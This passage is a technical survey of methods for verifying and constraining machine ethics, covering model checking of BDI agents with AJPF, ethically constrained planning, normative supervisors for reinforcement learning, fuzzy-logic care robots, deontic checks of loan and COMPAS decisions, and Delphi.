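3. Replace the outside world with a small program, the verification environment, that can supply any combination of these statements whenever the agent takes in information.
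4. Write the property in temporal logic, with extra symbols for what the agent believes and does.
5. Run the agent on one combination until it finishes or reaches a state that the search has already covered. Then go back to the last point where the environment could have supplied something else, and continue until no combination is left.

Dennis's 2021 slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, give a small example. An agent has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. The environment can supply an obstacle, a path, both or neither. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle.

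When there is both an obstacle and a path, both rules apply. If the program uses the first applicable rule on its list and the path rule comes first, the agent follows the path towards the obstacle. A tester might not think of this combination, but a model checker will reach it and report that run as a counterexample.

The verification environment doesn't have to be realistic, because a property that holds for every sequence of inputs also holds for the sequences the real world can produce. For example, obstacles can vanish and return from one moment to the next. The drawback is that the search may report failures that could never happen in reality.

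Verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, but not what it actually does (Fisher, 2015). In Dennis's example, the proof would show that the agent tries to stop, but not that its brakes work.

### The MCAPL framework

The group's software is the MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages) framework. One part, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, is a toolkit for building interpreters, which run code written in a BDI language such as Ethan. The other part is a model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and take a different path.

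Many model checkers examine a simplified model of a program, so an error in the model can hide an error in the program. AJPF can run the agent's own code, which is called program model checking. The result applies directly to that code, but the search needs more time and memory and can cover fewer states.

AJPF's properties combine temporal logic with symbols for agents. Besides □, which means "always", they use:

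- ◇p: p is true now or at some later moment
- B p: the agent believes p
- D a: the agent has attempted action a
- P p: p is perceptible in the environment, whether or not the agent believes it

A survey described MCAPL as unmaintained, but Dennis replied in 2021 that it was still actively maintained, with a new release every year.

### Ethan's choice of plan

The 2013 results concern the earlier example of an aircraft that meets an intruder head-on and can turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. Four ethical concerns are relevant:

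- φ₁: do not break the rule about turning right (rank 2)
- φ₂: do not break the low-flying rule (rank 2)
- φ₃: do not hit objects on the ground (rank 3)
- φ₄: do not hit an aircraft (rank 4)

The left turn violates φ₁, the return to base violates φ₄, and the emergency landing violates φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄. The verification environment let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four formulas:

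□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

Here concern(φ) means that the current plan violates φ, and others_violate(L) means that every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L. The last formula therefore means that the agent risks hitting an aircraft only if every untried plan carries the same risk. AJPF took 21 to 25 seconds to prove each formula and explored 54 states, each a snapshot of the program at one moment.

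Checking the formulas would detect an agent that returned to base before trying the left turn, because the left turn does not violate φ₄. But all four formulas would still hold if the agent chose the emergency landing, which also violates φ₂ and φ₃, over the return to base, because both plans violate φ₄. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

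The researchers call the work preliminary for two reasons. First, AJPF had no symbols for ethical concerns, so they made Ethan store extra beliefs about its plans purely for the proof. These beliefs could affect how the program runs, which is undesirable in code that engineers want to certify. Second, the researchers did not know how well the method would scale to larger problems.

Wider searches support the more general claim that Dennis and colleagues made for Ethan in 2016. In the search with unnamed plans and every combination of violated concerns, the agent always selected the least unethical plan. With four concerns, a plan can violate any of 16 combinations, so a choice between three plans would have 4,096 cases. This search supports the claim better than any single emergency does because it does not depend on which plans an engineer imagined.

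When the team varied which named plans were available, the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field, presumably no empty field, to land in. When they varied whether each plan succeeded, the agent again always chose the least unethical plan.

### The consequence engine on a grid

Winfield's group had written the consequence engine in Python and closely combined its ethical reasoning with the robot's ordinary choice of actions. AJPF needs Java code and a finite number of states, so in 2015 Dennis and colleagues wrote a new version of the engine and replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid.

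The hole was in the central square. The robot and two people, H1 and H2, started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. For each move, the program worked out which squares the robot would cross. It predicted a fall if the path included the hole and a collision if the path included a person. It also predicted that anyone next to the hole would fall in. The engine kept only the most ethical moves, and the robot chose the one that ended closest to its goal.

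AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because sometimes the hole lies directly between the robot and a person in danger. The robot would then fall in before reaching them.

The team proved a weaker property for each person instead. As Dennis's slides describe it, a person does not fall into the hole if the robot can always find a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger. For a person h, this is

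□(B danger(h) → B path_to(h)) → □¬B in_hole(h)

In the 2015 paper, this formula has "and" in place of the first arrow. Read literally, that version would hold trivially, because nobody is in danger at the start.

Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected the property to hold for both people, because if both moved towards the hole at once, the robot might have a safe path to each but time to save only one. The property held because of a detail of the set-up. The robot could not detect danger until somebody had moved, and its own first move always took it to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. Whenever both people were then in danger, the hole blocked its path to H2. The team point out that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares.

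### Why the probabilities differed from the experiments

The team also exported the model from AJPF to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the PRISM analysis, H1 never falls into the hole, and H2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875. The table compares these results with Winfield's experiments on small wheeled robots.

| | Wheeled robots | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person stays out of the hole | About 58% of runs | 100% |
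| Both people stay out of the hole | 9% of runs | About 28% |

PRISM's figures are correct for the grid, but the grid is a crude model of the arena. The robot on the grid could reach any square in one step, whereas a real one often ran out of time. The people on the grid moved or stood still at random, while the proxy humans in the arena headed steadily for the hole.

Bremner and colleagues later concluded from the mismatch that it is hard to extract an accurate model of ethical reasoning when the reasoning is written in Python and embedded in a larger Python program. In their own robot, they therefore kept the ethical reasoning separate from the rest of the program and automated the extraction of the model.

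### The engine without a world

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. There are 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored them all. One of the properties it proved was

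□((B selected(a₁) ∧ B outcome(a₁, person_in_hole)) → (B outcome(a₂, person_in_hole) ∧ B outcome(a₃, person_in_hole) ∧ B outcome(a₄, person_in_hole)))

Therefore, if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a person in the hole, it predicts that every other action would do the same. Another property is that if the engine selects an action that would put the robot in the hole, each alternative would also put the robot there, put a person there, or involve a person in a collision. Dennis and colleagues report no state counts or running times for the engine.

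The engine therefore has the right priorities in every case, yet H2 falls into the hole in about 72% of runs on the grid. These results are compatible because a proof that each choice is correct does not show that a series of choices will turn out well. When the robot moved to the far corner, nobody was in danger, so the engine did not exclude the move. The engine simulates one action at a time and cannot detect that a harmless move will leave it with only bad options later, a limitation that Dennis and colleagues acknowledge.

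### Checking the order of Asimov's laws

The agent in the Asimov-based robot compares tasks under the first law (protect people), then the second (obey orders) and then the third (protect itself).

Bremner and colleagues wrote the agent with BDIPython, their own Python library for BDI programs. Software automatically converts the agent into a Java data structure that AJPF can check. During the check, the verification environment supplies the result of each comparison without calculating any distances. For each law and each pair of tasks, the result can be that the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is.

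With two tasks there is one pair, so the three laws allow 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks make three pairs, which allow 27³ = 19,683. In general, n tasks make n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Tasks | Pairs | Combinations for the three laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 19,683 |
| 4 | 6 | 387,420,489 |
| 5 | 10 | About 2 × 10¹⁴ |

The environment also sets whether the person is close to danger and, when the laws leave tasks tied, which of them has the shorter walk or the longer wait. Counting only the tie-break that applies gives 108 cases for two tasks and 314,928 for three.

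Write t₁ ≺₁ t₂ if task t₁ is better than t₂ under the first law, and use ≺₂ and ≺₃ in the same way for the other laws. Bremner and colleagues checked one property for each law:

□(B chosen(t₁) → ¬P(t₂ ≺₁ t₁))

□((B chosen(t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺₂ t₁)) → P(t₁ ≺₁ t₂))

□((B chosen(t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺₃ t₁)) → (P(t₁ ≺₁ t₂) ∨ P(t₁ ≺₂ t₂)))

The agent never chooses a task if another is better for the person's safety. It chooses a task that is worse for obeying an order only if that task is better for the person's safety. It chooses a task that is worse for its own safety only if that task is better under one of the other two laws. The paper's first and third formulas conflict with its definition of ≺, so these versions follow its explanation in words.

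AJPF proved all three properties for two tasks in less than a minute each. For three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the search after a week without a result. They got a result only after restricting the combinations the environment could supply.

| | Two tasks | Three tasks, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
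| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States explored | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

### Comparisons that contradict one another

The restrictions were necessary for another reason as well. The original environment chose each comparison separately, so it could report that t₁ is better than t₂, t₂ better than t₃, and t₃ better than t₁. No task is then the best, and BDIPython selects none. This does not violate any of the three formulas, which apply only to tasks that the agent chooses. An agent that never chose anything would satisfy them all. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tested whether the agent eventually chooses a task:

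◇(B chosen(t₁) ∨ B chosen(t₂) ∨ B chosen(t₃))

AJPF quickly found a counterexample, caused by inconsistent comparisons of this kind. The team then assumed that the comparisons under each law are transitive, so that if t₁ is better than t₂ and t₂ is better than t₃, t₁ is also better than t₃. They also assumed that the overall ranking is transitive and never places each of two tasks above the other. With these assumptions, AJPF proved in about three days that the agent always chooses a task.

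The assumption about the overall ranking is not redundant. Suppose that, under the first law, t₁ is better than t₂ and t₃ ties with both. Under the second law, t₂ is better than t₃, and t₃ is better than t₁. Each law's ranking is transitive, but in the overall ranking t₁ is better than t₂, t₂ is better than t₃, and t₃ is better than t₁.

Real distances cannot produce this conflict. Tasks that are safe enough all tie for first place, and the rest follow in strict order because the team assume that no two tasks have exactly the same value. For three tasks under one law, 19 of the 27 combinations are transitive, but only 10 can come from real distances. The restricted search therefore still included impossible cases, which made it slower but did not weaken the proof. Bremner and colleagues also give informal proofs, based on simple facts about objects in space, that their two assumptions hold.

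They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But in the rescue experiments the agent compared five, because the controller had already proposed two. Three tasks still seem to be enough, for a different reason. The agent chooses a task only if it beats every other task in a direct comparison, so a violation of these properties would always involve just two tasks. And because the tie-breaks leave no overall ties, any five tasks have a consistent ranking if every three of them do. This argument depends on how people read the program, and AJPF did not check it.

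### The claim to be the first

Bremner and colleagues say they have demonstrated what they believe is "the first formally verified ethical robot", and note in a footnote that the scenario was a simple laboratory one. The group had already published proofs about Ethan and the consequence engine. However, Ethan controlled a hypothetical aircraft and used a language invented for the purpose, and the 2015 proofs concerned a new version of the consequence engine, not the Python program that had controlled the wheeled robots. In 2019 the team verified an existing robot's decision module, which was written in a widely used language.

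The claim is fair if it refers to that module, but AJPF checked a model that the conversion software had built from the Python code, not the code itself. The conversion accepts only a limited form of Python. The body of a rule, for example, cannot contain loops or "if" statements. Python also has no official mathematical definition of what its programs do, which makes it harder to prove that the conversion is faithful. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a model checker that works directly on Python.

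The automatic conversion is still a practical advance. Once a programmer has written the agent in BDIPython and listed its inputs, AJPF carries out the remaining steps automatically. Many other methods require someone to rewrite the program by hand in a modelling language or to guide the proof.

### Juno in changing contexts

Juno changes its ethical model when the context changes, so a proof for one context is not enough. In 2021 Dennis and colleagues had the verification environment vary all the facts that Juno's contexts and inferences depend on, such as whether it is night and whether there is a fire. Six such facts would allow up to 64 combinations at any moment. AJPF searched every sequence of changes, including a fire that starts after dark while the children are noisy.

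They proved one safety property, for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent:

□(B fire → ◇ D evacuate)

One property to check is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. This is a reasonable minimum, but it sets no deadline, so an agent that waited ten minutes would satisfy it. It also requires only an attempt, which can fail. In the earlier smart home example, residents could not leave in the dark, however often the system told them to. An agent that evacuated the house every evening would also satisfy the property, so engineers would need another one to exclude false alarms.

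Dennis and colleagues expect counterexamples to be especially useful when residents edit the rules themselves. If a family's new rule about screen time conflicted with the fire property, AJPF would return a specific situation in which the system failed to evacuate. The family could then see what was wrong with the rule.

### What lies outside the proofs

All these results depend on the agent's beliefs. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and aim instead to show that it acts for the right reasons. Engineers have to use other means to check the labels on Ethan's plans, the simulators' predictions, the robots' movements and the agent's perception. For example, if the four cameras that tracked the Asimov-based robot and the person misplaced the person by a metre, the agent could choose the wrong task without violating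 any of the three properties.

Another, less obvious gap in the verification of the Asimov-based robot is that AJPF does not check how the robot compares distances. The distance thresholds and the code that applies them belong to the verification environment, which supplies only the results of comparisons. As noted earlier, the paper's printed definition of a better task is reversed. A robot programmed with that definition would prefer tasks that bring people closer to danger, yet it would pass all three checks. The evidence that the program compared distances correctly comes from the experiments with real robots, which covered only a few situations but included parts of the system that the model checker left out.

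Checking the agent separately keeps the search small, since AJPF doesn't have to explore every position of every joint. Engineers can test the controllers by established methods and measure the accuracy of the sensors. But they can combine these results only if each component meets the assumptions used in checking the next.

### When there are too many cases

Adding one task increased the number of states from 1,192 to more than 1.7 million, even with the restrictions. Model checkers often have this problem, because each new input multiplies the number of combinations. It is particularly serious for ethical agents, which should consider more options when the obvious ones are bad.

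One remedy is to exclude more of the impossible cases. For five tasks, real distances allow 206 orderings under each law, which reduces the combinations across the three laws from 2 × 10¹⁴ to about 8.7 million. But AJPF explored only about seven states per second in its fastest search with three tasks. At that speed, it would need about two weeks even if each combination took only one state.

Faster tools would also help. AJPF is slow because it is designed to check real programs. Bremner and colleagues concede that they used it on a model, so they had the slowness without the benefit of checking the program itself. They suggest building a custom model checker for Python, or running BDIPython in Jython, a version of Python that runs on Java's virtual machine. With Jython, AJPF might be able to check the code directly, although this would not reduce the number of combinations.

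Every restriction on the environment adds an assumption, and the proof does not apply if that assumption is false. Bremner and colleagues address this with runtime verification. Engineers write the assumptions once, in a formal notation called a trace expression. Software then converts them into the environment for the model checker and into a monitor that runs on the finished machine. If the monitor detects that an assumption has been violated, it can react.

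Designers still have to decide how the machine should react. Stopping may be safe for a delivery robot, but a rescue robot that stops might let someone walk into danger. The monitor can detect only violations of assumptions that engineers have written down. On the Asimov-based robot, it could detect a circular ranking of three tasks but not an error in where the cameras located a person, because incorrect distances can still produce a consistent ranking.

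## Guarantees for probabilistic and learned behaviour

AJPF could check Ethan and the Asimov-based robot because their choices depend on a few rules and a limited list of true-or-false beliefs. Many machines do not work this way. A driverless car must plan actions whose results it can predict only with some probability. A robot that learns by trial and error stores what it learns as a large set of numbers, and its developers may be unable to find the ones that make it avoid people.

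Formal verification tries to establish that

E, M ⊨ P

where M is the program or a model of it, E is its environment, P is the property, and ⊨ means that the property holds. Traditionally, P is a formula in a discrete logic, as Almahasneh, Garcia and Jelínek explain in *Trustworthy AI*, a set of notes on work by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. With learned behaviour, all three parts can be statistical. "The robot never enters the hole" may have to become "the robot enters the hole in at most one run in a million", which nobody can prove without good probabilities for the environment.

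The inputs are also too numerous to try one by one, since even a picture of 100 black or white pixels has more than 10³⁰ versions. The slides *Trustworthy AI New Properties for New Complex Systems* therefore favour methods for continuous quantities, such as interval analysis, which calculates limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. An AJPF formula such as B fire also makes sense only if the program stores a belief about fire, which a neural network may not do.

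Most researchers in machine ethics have responded by keeping the ethical rules explicit and leaving the rest of the behaviour to planning or learning.

### Planning within a moral constraint

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, describe the machine's task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It contains:

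- a set of states, such as driving on a highway at the speed limit
- a set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a, s′), the immediate reward for that step
- d(s), the probability of starting in state s

A policy π determines what the machine does in every state. Its value, V^π, is the total reward the machine can expect from following it. The calculation multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step that precedes it, so later rewards count for less. Ordinary planning looks for the policy with the highest value.

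Svegliato and his colleagues add a moral principle, ρ, which classifies each policy as moral or immoral. It uses separate ethical information, such as a list of forbidden states. The problem is then to

maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

The principle is not part of the reward, so saving time cannot make up for violating it. Because the principle applies to the whole policy, the machine also plans for where its first move will lead. The consequence engine on the grid could not plan ahead in this way, and its harmless first move left it with only bad options. Svegliato and colleagues call ethical governors "myopic" for the same reason.

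To solve the problem, the program works with occupancy measures. Write μ(s, a) for the discounted number of times the machine can expect to take action a in state s. The program looks for the values of μ that maximise

Σ μ(s, a) T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′)

added up over all s, a and s′, while keeping every μ(s, a) at 0 or above and satisfying, for each state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a)

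This equation requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The moral principle becomes another constraint on μ. If that constraint is linear, linear programming can find the best policy. Svegliato and colleagues give linear versions of three ethical theories.

| Theory | What developers supply | When a policy is moral |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | Forbidden states | Its actions have no chance of leading to a forbidden state |
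| Prima facie duties | Duties, a penalty for neglecting each one, and a tolerance | The expected total penalty does not exceed the tolerance |
| Virtue ethics | Examples of how a virtuous person acted | Each action matches what that person did in the same state |

They acknowledge that these versions are simplified. For Ross, a weightier duty overrides a lighter one in a given situation, whereas in these versions the penalties add up. A limit on the expected penalty can also allow a small chance of disaster. A policy with a 1% chance of a penalty of 300 has an expected penalty of 3, the same as a policy that is certain to incur a penalty of 3.

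The ban on forbidden states holds as long as the developers know which outcomes are possible, even if the probabilities in their model are wrong. The limit on neglected duties also requires the probabilities to be right.

Some tasks may have no moral policy. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider the task or the ethical information. This method lets developers discover the conflict before the machine is in use.

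### The price of morality on the road

Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a small city. The speed limit was 25, 45 or 75 miles per hour, depending on the road, and the car could drive at the limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. Pedestrian traffic had a 0.2 probability of being heavy and was otherwise light.

Without ethics, the car took the shortest route and drove above the speed limit. The table lists the "price of morality", the loss of value compared with that policy, for three journeys. Since the rewards reflect travel time, a greater loss roughly means a slower journey.

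| Ethical setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid driving above the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also forbid driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
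| Follow examples of cautious driving | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Also follow examples that avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The second and sixth rows are identical, although one represents divine command theory and the other virtue ethics. In both, the car drives at the speed limit when pedestrian traffic is light and below it when pedestrian traffic is heavy. The details developers enter can therefore affect the car's behaviour more than the theory they choose.

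With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes drove above the speed limit on its first road in light pedestrian traffic, and drove at the limit there in heavy traffic. It neglected its duty to be careful because this saved time and the tolerance allowed it. The car has no incentive to use less than the full tolerance when using more would save time.

In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics each programmed the car twice, once with the prima facie duties framework and once by changing the rewards. The car was allowed to drive above the limit in light pedestrian traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per journey on average. It was never allowed to drive above the limit in heavy traffic. All the policies made with the framework met these requirements and were as fast as possible, with exactly the one permitted violation. Most of those made by changing the rewards were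 either too aggressive or slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the framework, compared with 45 when changing the rewards.

The study had few participants, and its requirements suited the framework, because a tolerance expresses limits such as "at most once on average". The study is still good evidence that even people experienced with this kind of model find it hard to express a moral limit through rewards.

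### A theorem prover that supervises a learner

Svegliato's planner starts with a complete model of its task. A reinforcement learning agent has no such model and learns from rewards which actions work well in each state. Developers often teach it to behave by deducting points for bad actions, so they have to identify the bad actions in every state and decide how many points to deduct for each.

In 2021 Emery Neufeld, of TU Wien in Vienna, and three colleagues gave the job of identifying them to a theorem prover. Their "normative supervisor" works in five steps:

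1. It turns the current state into facts, such as "the light is red".
2. It combines these facts with a set of norms.
3. The prover derives which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the one it values most from the rest.
5. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor allows only those that violate the norms least.

The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule or an exception can override a rule. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car at a red light. The law forbids the car to proceed but permits it to turn right if this is safe. The program also needs definitions, such as that turning right counts as proceeding and that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The prover's running time grows linearly with the size of the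 theory, so this logic avoids DCEC's undecidability.

The supervisor guarantees that the agent never takes an action the prover has found forbidden if a permitted one is available. But it reacts only to the current state. In another of Neufeld's examples, a car has to turn back when it reaches private land it may not enter, although it could have chosen a different road from the start.

Neufeld therefore also used the prover during training. Whenever the agent takes a forbidden action, it receives a fixed penalty p:

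penalty(s, a) = p if the norms forbid a in state s, and 0 otherwise (with p < 0)

The agent learns to predict future penalties and future rewards separately. It can then choose actions by a weighted sum of the two predictions, or it can first select the actions with the smallest predicted penalties and use predicted rewards only to choose among them.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty p does not affect which policies count as ethical. An ethical policy is one with the best possible expected total of penalties, and changing p multiplies every policy's total by the same positive number. With a weighted sum, however, developers still have to find a large enough weight for the penalties.

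If later penalties count for less, this definition can also lead the "ethical" policy to accept two later violations to avoid one now. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten steps later together count as about 0.7.

### Pac-Man learns benevolence

Neufeld tested the method on a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, with a 5-by-3 grid and one ghost. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food and loses if the ghost catches him. After he eats a special pellet, the ghost turns blue and he can eat it for 200 extra points. Under the norms, Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

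| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary learner with supervisor | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Learner trained with penalties | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Learner trained with penalties, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Both ways of combining penalties and rewards gave the same results. The supervisor alone stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts but made him play very badly, because he had learned a strategy that depended on eating them. Training with penalties produced a better strategy, but he still ate about 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Using both methods together gave the best results, with only one violation, which occurred when Pac-Man accidentally ran into the ghost just as he ate the pellet.

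A larger maze with two ghosts had too many states for the agent to learn a separate value for each, so it estimated values from a few features, such as how many ghosts were nearby. In this maze, Pac-Man could get trapped between two edible ghosts and have to eat one. Over 1,000 games, the supervised ordinary learner ate about 43 ghosts, the learner trained with penalties about 34, and the combination of the two about 21. A learner that strictly prioritised avoiding penalties never left its starting position, where it could not break a norm.

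Neufeld then changed the norms to permit eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The prover handled this correctly, but the learner kept avoiding both because its features did not record a ghost's colour. With separate features for the two colours, it ate blue ghosts freely but also ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. A correct set of norms therefore does not guarantee that an agent can learn to follow them.

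The penalties also don't distinguish worse violations from milder ones. Suppose a care robot must stay out of a patient's room at night, but must be quiet if it does go in. The supervisor's theory forbids both quiet and noisy entry, because each conflicts with staying out. Both incur the same penalty, so the penalties don't train the robot to be quiet. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how much of the set of norms an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn from them.

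*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis, extends this approach by combining Neufeld's learner with a component that weighs stakeholders' arguments about which norms apply. The agent's penalties can then reflect disagreement between, say, a patient and a nurse. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from the agent's policy. They propose a deontic logic that designers can use to work out what an agent ought to do, compare this with what its policy does, and change the policy to remove any conflict.

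### Learning reasons from feedback

Neufeld's agent learns to obey norms that people have already written. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, wants the agent to learn the norms as well, in a form people can read.

In her main example, a robot has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the water, and others who have already fallen in and will drown without help. The robot's moral knowledge consists of default rules, which lead from a fact to an obligation:

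person_in_water → rescue

person_on_bridge → do_not_push

A ranking of the rules determines which obligation comes first if the robot cannot meet both.

The robot starts without these rules. If it walks past a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the first rule. It learns how to rank the rules from further feedback. GenEth also learns an explicit principle from cases, but before the machine acts, whereas Dargasz's agent corrects its rules after making a mistake.

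Separate components then carry out the obligations. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, can enforce a prohibition such as not pushing anyone, while the robot trains a neural network to perform the rescue. The shield can rule out a push if its model of the bridge is accurate, but the network may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Dargasz built a prototype and reports that in initial tests it learned the rules from feedback and acted on the resulting obligations. The moral judge in these tests was a rule-based program, so the tests show that the robot can recover rules someone has already written. They do not show that it could learn sensible rules from people who disagree or give inconsistent feedback.

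The ranking may also need closer examination. Dargasz suggests that if a robot had learned to put rescue first, it would arguably be reasoning soundly when it pushed someone off the bridge to save a drowning person. The principle of double effect would forbid the push if it were the means of rescue. With explicit rules, people can find such a verdict and object to it, but only if they check for it.

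### Degrees of truth

Uncertainty can also come from vague concepts. For example, a patient's condition may be neither clearly serious nor clearly mild. Fuzzy logic represents this vagueness by giving statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A degree of 0.7 for "the illness is severe" means the description fits fairly well, not that there is a 70% chance of severe illness.

When a patient refuses medicine, Dyoub and Lisi's care robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10. It converts each rating into degrees of truth for labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" severity. Its rules then produce a risk between 0% and 100%.

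To check the rules, Dyoub and Lisi convert them into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which each place represents a statement and each transition represents a rule. When the places leading into a transition are filled, the transition "fires" and fills the next place. For example, "low severity" and "good mental condition" fill "low risk", which in turn fills "accept the refusal". The robot's six rules become twelve simpler ones, which give a net with twelve places and twelve transitions.

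A program then builds a graph of the states the net can reach. A loop in the graph would reveal circular reasoning, and a missing place or transition would reveal a gap. The check is exhaustive, but it treats each place as either filled or empty, so it cannot show whether the robot's decision changes sensibly as the severity rises from 5.9 to 6.1.

The degrees of truth return when Dyoub and Lisi compare the model with the experts' expected answers. The truth of a conclusion is the lowest truth among a rule's conditions, multiplied by the certainty of the rule. If "severe illness" is true to degree 0.9, "bad mental condition" to degree 0.8, and the rule has a certainty of 0.9, the result for "high risk" is

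min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

This passes the experts' test, which required more than 0.70, but the test covers only one point and not the values around it. Dyoub and Lisi had so far programmed only the part that estimates risk. Their design allows a system to learn its decision rules from data, but in the current version people write the rules by hand.

### Checking decisions instead of the program

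Engineers can also check the decisions a learned program has already made instead of the program itself. Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, wrote properties about fairness and explanation in a logic that combines obligation and permission with "always", "eventually" and "until". They used the solver Z3 to check two sets of records against these properties, one of loan decisions and one from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

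Priya T.V. and Rao report that both systems violated some of the properties and so were unethical by the paper's standard. But several of the printed tests do not match their descriptions. The table lists the five tests for loans.

| Property | Reported result | What the printed test amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives every applicant a decision | Satisfied | Each applicant is approved or not approved, which is true of any records |
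| The system approves applicants with enough credit or income | Satisfied | The same as the description |
| Similar applicants get the same decision | Not satisfied | The same, with similarity based on credit score and income |
| Decisions do not depend on gender | Not satisfied | Every applicant must be a woman and must be refused |
| Refused applicants can appeal | Satisfied | A refusal itself counts as permission to appeal |

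The fault in the fourth test comes from forbidding a conditional. The formula is ¬P(woman → approved), which in this logic means O(¬(woman → approved)). As in Singh's formula for maxims, denying the whole conditional is too strong, because it requires

O(woman ∧ ¬approved)

Any set of records that includes a man would violate the property, however fair the decisions were. Two of the three properties that COMPAS failed have the same form. The third would require everyone who is not African-American to have reoffended, because the field that stands for "the system assesses this person" appears to record whether the person reoffended.

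The third loan property is testable because two similar applicants with different decisions are enough to refute it. Priya and Rao attribute the failure to gender, but the formula does not mention gender. To test whether gender caused the difference, engineers would need to give the system two applications that differ only in gender, and recorded decisions seldom contain such pairs.

Some of the general theorems also depend on very strong assumptions. For example, Priya and Rao prove that a biased system that keeps learning will eventually lose its bias in use, but they take it as an axiom that any system that keeps learning will do so. This claim most needs evidence, because feedback can also make a bias worse.

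Priya and Rao also acknowledge that they check recorded decisions rather than the program's internal workings, and they do not present the results as findings about the systems in actual use. Checking records can reveal a violation, but finding none cannot show that the next decision will be fair.

The rules on consent and financial data in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* apply a similar logic to a narrower problem. They come partly from an institutional ethics review and a data protection assessment. Consent to a project is easier to define than the fairness of its decisions.

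### Delphi and learned moral judgments

Language models can give moral verdicts without explicit norms. Delphi, released in 2021, was an early attempt to train one for this purpose. Liwei Jiang and her colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, largely from crowdworkers in the United States. A user describes an action, and Delphi replies with a short verdict such as "it's rude". The team tested it by comparing its verdicts with people's judgments of situations outside the training data.

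Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that such data show what some people think, not what anyone ought to do. Averaging crowdworkers' opinions does not turn them into norms, yet a model that answers "it's wrong" presents them as norms. Delphi's developers replied that the model is meant to describe people's judgments, not to give moral advice, and accepted that learning from judgments would need to be combined with top-down principles.

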